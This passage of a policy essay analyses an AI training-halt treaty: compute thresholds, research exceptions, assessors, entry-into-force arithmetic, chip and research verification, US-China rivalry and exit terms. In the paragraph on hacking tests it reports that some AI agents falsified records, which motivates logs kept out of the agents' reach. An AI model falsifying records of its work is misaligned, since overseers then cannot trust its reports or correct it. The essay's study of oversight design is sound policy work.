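The London framework for ocean fertilisation sorts projects by purpose and quality before it looks at their risks. A repaired clause could borrow that order and keep the number as one of several triggers:

1. Governments shall not allow a listed activity unless an assessment finds that it is legitimate safety research.
2. The list contains training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, counting all training of the same model together, tests of dangerous abilities on advanced models, and research likely to cut the compute that training requires.
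3. The applicants must show that they have a real question and cannot answer it with a smaller model. They may not sell the resulting model, and outside scientists must review the plan before work starts.
4. The applicants must predict what could go wrong, show how they will contain it and state when they will stop.

The company's assistant now fails because it is a product. If the company resubmits the run as research, it has to explain why a smaller model would not be enough. Counting all the training together also stops the company from doing part of the work under another name. To prevent this, the 2025 draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of an existing model.

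The hacking test now needs approval and could probably get it. As in London's impact hypothesis, the team would state that it expects the agents to stay inside the test network, then plan for what to do if they don't. Because some of OpenAI's agents falsified records, the assessors should also require logs that the agents cannot access.

The new training method shows a flaw in copying the London test. It addresses a real question, and its inventors may want no money and would gladly publish. It meets all four of London's scientific criteria, but publishing it does the damage. The London parties required publication because even a disappointing result about iron and plankton helps everyone. For work that makes dangerous models cheaper to build, assessors would have to judge the result as well as the motive, and sometimes keep the result confidential. Article VIII goes further and forbids parties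 to fund, teach or publish prohibited research. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a precedent. It makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, though the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is constitutional.

The halt would hinder some safety work, because a technique that makes a model more honest may also make it more capable, and the two effects are hard to separate in advance. The 2025 draft also limits runs above 10²² FLOP to methods on an approved list, so researchers would need approval before testing a new safety technique on a larger model. These restrictions could also prolong the halt, since better safety research is one of the conditions for lifting it.

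Scher and colleagues answer that the draft leaves existing models available, allows controlled research and lets the technical body exempt safety evaluations. They also reject a short pause in which advanced AI would do the safety research, because early systems might be unable to solve the problem or might not be trustworthy. That is a reasonable case for caution about automated research, but it does not address the delay for a human team waiting for permission. As in the SPICE case, the assessors should have a deadline, after which a safety project below the prohibited threshold can go ahead.

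### Who assesses

In the LOHAFEX and ARIA cases, the funder approved its own tests. Research exceptions are especially vulnerable to this conflict of interest. Gupta and colleagues note that the whaling convention allows scientific whaling under special permits that governments report to the International Whaling Commission. Governments issue these permits themselves. In 2014 the International Court of Justice found that Japan's Antarctic whaling permits were not for purposes of scientific research.

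The AI proposals differ on how to avoid this. Under the 2025 draft, an American and a Chinese inspector must both approve any run above 10²² FLOP. The developer must also give the technical body supervised access to its training code and data. Neither country could then excuse its own companies, but each could block a competitor's work or learn from it.

Scholefield and colleagues rely on national safety institutes that would accept one another's results. This protects company secrets better, but an institute may have the access and security clearance to test only models made in its own country, so each government would judge its own companies. The tests are also immature. The British institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, so the treaty needs to specify what happens when a result is unclear. Some of the proposals under review would make developers prove safety,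 much as the non-use group wants for solar geoengineering. Luca Righetti, a researcher cited in the same review, would instead design tests so convincing that a bad result would persuade politicians to intervene.

A drafter could divide reviews by project size and risk. National institutes would assess small projects, while a joint panel would review large training runs and the riskiest tests before the government made its decision. The panel should have a fixed deadline and publish its reasons as far as security permits.

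### Two entry-into-force clauses

To see how the London Protocol's two-thirds rule would work for AI, suppose 60 states negotiate a treaty. The United States hosts 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China hosts 15 per cent, five other states host 2 per cent each, and the remaining 53 share the last 5 per cent equally. These shares are made up to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Clause | Acceptances needed | Computing power covered when it takes effect | Who can block it |
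|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of the 60 states | 40 | Under 4 per cent, if the smallest states accept first | Any 21 states |
| All seven large holders, by name | 7 | At least 95 per cent | Any one of the seven |
| States holding 90 per cent of computing power | As few as 5 | At least 90 per cent | The United States or China |

Under the two-thirds rule, the treaty could enter into force without restraining any state that matters. A large state that accepted early might also be bound while its rival was not, so each would wait. If three states accepted every year, the recent pace under the London Protocol, the 40 acceptances needed would take 13 years. Without limits on algorithms, progress at the historical rate would by then have cut the computation needed for a given capability more than a millionfold, making the threshold meaningless.

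A list of named states solves that problem but lets any one of them block the treaty. The nuclear test ban treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and nine still have not. A clause based on shares is easier to satisfy. In the example, the United States, China and any three of the five middle-sized holders would be enough, so no single middle-sized state could block the treaty. The Paris climate agreement used a rule of this type, requiring 55 parties with 55 per cent of emissions, and took effect in under a year. But each country set its own target under Paris, which made the agreement much easier to accept.

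The required share also has to be high enough that the treaty cannot take effect for the United States without China. An 80 per cent rule would allow that in the example, and no American government would accept it. Negotiators should fix each country's share on the day of signature, so that new members do not change the threshold as they do under the London Protocol. They would also have to decide whether an American company's data centre in Norway counts towards the American or the Norwegian share.

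The articles on revision and withdrawal in the 2025 draft do not specify how many acceptances are required, although the design depends on the United States and China. Finke assumes that China and all the NATO members sign.

### Can anyone check?

AI developers depend on chips much as Planktos depended on a port that Spain could close. The 2025 draft requires governments to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities within 120 days. Sixteen H100s would need about two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, while a thousand would need less than two weeks. Inspectors could therefore ignore hobbyists, but they would need to find any medium-sized warehouse of undeclared chips.

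*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement into preventing anyone from acquiring uncontrolled resources, detecting any capacity outside the control system, and stopping escapes from it. The paper calls the compute level at which a measure stops working that measure's "enforcement breaking point". As algorithms improve, dangerous training needs fewer chips, so more actors can break the rule and tracking becomes harder.

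Restrictions on research are the hardest part of the treaty to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those innovations took fewer than eight H100s to develop, and no known method could find every cluster of that size, so critics who say that governments cannot verify the treaty are right about this kind of work.

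Governments can monitor people as well as machines. Scher catalogues 28 possible mechanisms, including resident auditors, interviews with researchers, AI that screens company code, and rewards for whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than two billion dollars since 2010. The people able to advance the frontier probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands. Many ideas that work on eight chips fail at scale, so a team that wants to be sure needs a larger experiment, which is easier to detect. Scher informally estimates that criminal penalties would cut effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, but he calls the figure speculative.

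Two of those replies may soon weaken. As AI systems take over the research, counting human experts will reveal less, and a copied model is much harder to track than a person. But monitoring AI systems raises fewer privacy objections than monitoring employees, so the systems inspectors know about would be easier to monitor closely.

Under the 2025 draft, a surprise inspection of a suspected site requires the agreement of the whole Executive Council, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. The chemical weapons treaty gives no such right of refusal, although no state has ever used its surprise inspections. Drafters could bar council members from voting on inspections of themselves. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss verification based on oversight, technical proof and computing infrastructure, and warn that these methods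 differ in maturity.

A treaty needs matching domestic law to deal with actors who ignore its rules, as the Haida Gwaii case showed. The 2025 draft therefore requires each party to enact penalties strong enough to deter violations. It also covers a company that hires a researcher in a second country to run chips in a third, so evaders could gain little by moving as Make Sunsets did.

### The race with rivals and outsiders

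In September 2026 the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a single Saturday, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists obstacles to a slowdown, including competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump. The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, in *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), suspected that the companies wanted to protect their market dominance. It pointed out that they were still adding computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares.

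China's suspicion about the motive matters because a treaty that freezes everyone in place favors whoever leads. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept permanent second place and that the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. But such pressure may confirm China's suspicion. The trailing country could find a freeze easier to accept if the treaty promised it some access to the permitted systems, as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty promises access to peaceful nuclear technology.

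The usual American objection is that if the United States stops, China will overtake it, and if both stop, somebody else will. Scher and colleagues largely agree with this objection to partial deals. They estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

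*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) partly addresses how fast a follower catches up, using an economic model in which the follower advances through its own research and through ideas that spread from the leader. In the model, the follower has less to learn as the gap narrows, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead alone suggests.

Others question whether racing serves either country. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Both arguments depend on verification, because each country has to be confident that the other is also constrained. In Gan's model, cooperation can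 hold if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the deal. Cooperation therefore depends on how much danger each government perceives, since one that sees only lost profits in a pause will not pay for thousands of inspectors.

Supporters of the treaty have a better way to deal with countries that refuse to sign than climate negotiators had. Nobody can withhold sunlight or sulphur from those countries, but the United States, China and the chip-making states could withhold most of the advanced chips for as long as frontier training needs large numbers of them.

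### How the rule ends

The CBD's parties did not name anyone to decide when their moratorium should end, and earlier treaties give little guidance. None of the eight major security and environmental agreements that Finke surveyed states a goal that would end the whole treaty once reached. They mostly set out how one country may leave.

Finke compares several possible triggers for lifting the restrictions. A fixed date is easy to verify, but reaching it would not show that AI had become safe, and developers would spend the last year preparing to race. A long period without AI accidents might only show that the restrictions were working. A council of experts could judge the risk more accurately, but governments may not want to hand over the decision. Finke therefore postpones the hardest part by giving the new organisation five years to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse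 and severe social disruption. If the parties cannot agree on them, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

The outcome if the parties disagree matters more than the list of conditions. Under Finke's plan the limit lapses unless the parties act, so a country that wants to resume training only has to refuse an extension. The 2025 draft has no end date, and the United States and China must both agree to relax it, so either one can prolong the halt indefinitely. A compromise would keep the limit in place by default but require the parties to review published evidence and vote at fixed intervals, and a large majority could relax it.

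The drafts also differ on how a country may leave early. Finke suggests four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months and the parties would need time to respond to an outsider building one. Scher and colleagues require twelve months, during which the departing country must surrender or disable its large chip clusters. That is safer for those who remain, but a government that has decided to race is unlikely to give up its chips first. North Korea kept its nuclear programme when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

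A pause becomes harder to sustain over time if chip production continues. Gan shows that as computing power grows, a secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the other side less time to react. In one worked example, cooperation holds only through month 18.9, a figure that depends on the assumptions but is less than a third of Finke's five years. A drafter who wants a five-year halt would therefore also need to limit the growth of computing power or make monitoring stricter each year. Scher and colleagues schedule their first review conference after three years, by which time the agreement in Gan's example would no longer hold.
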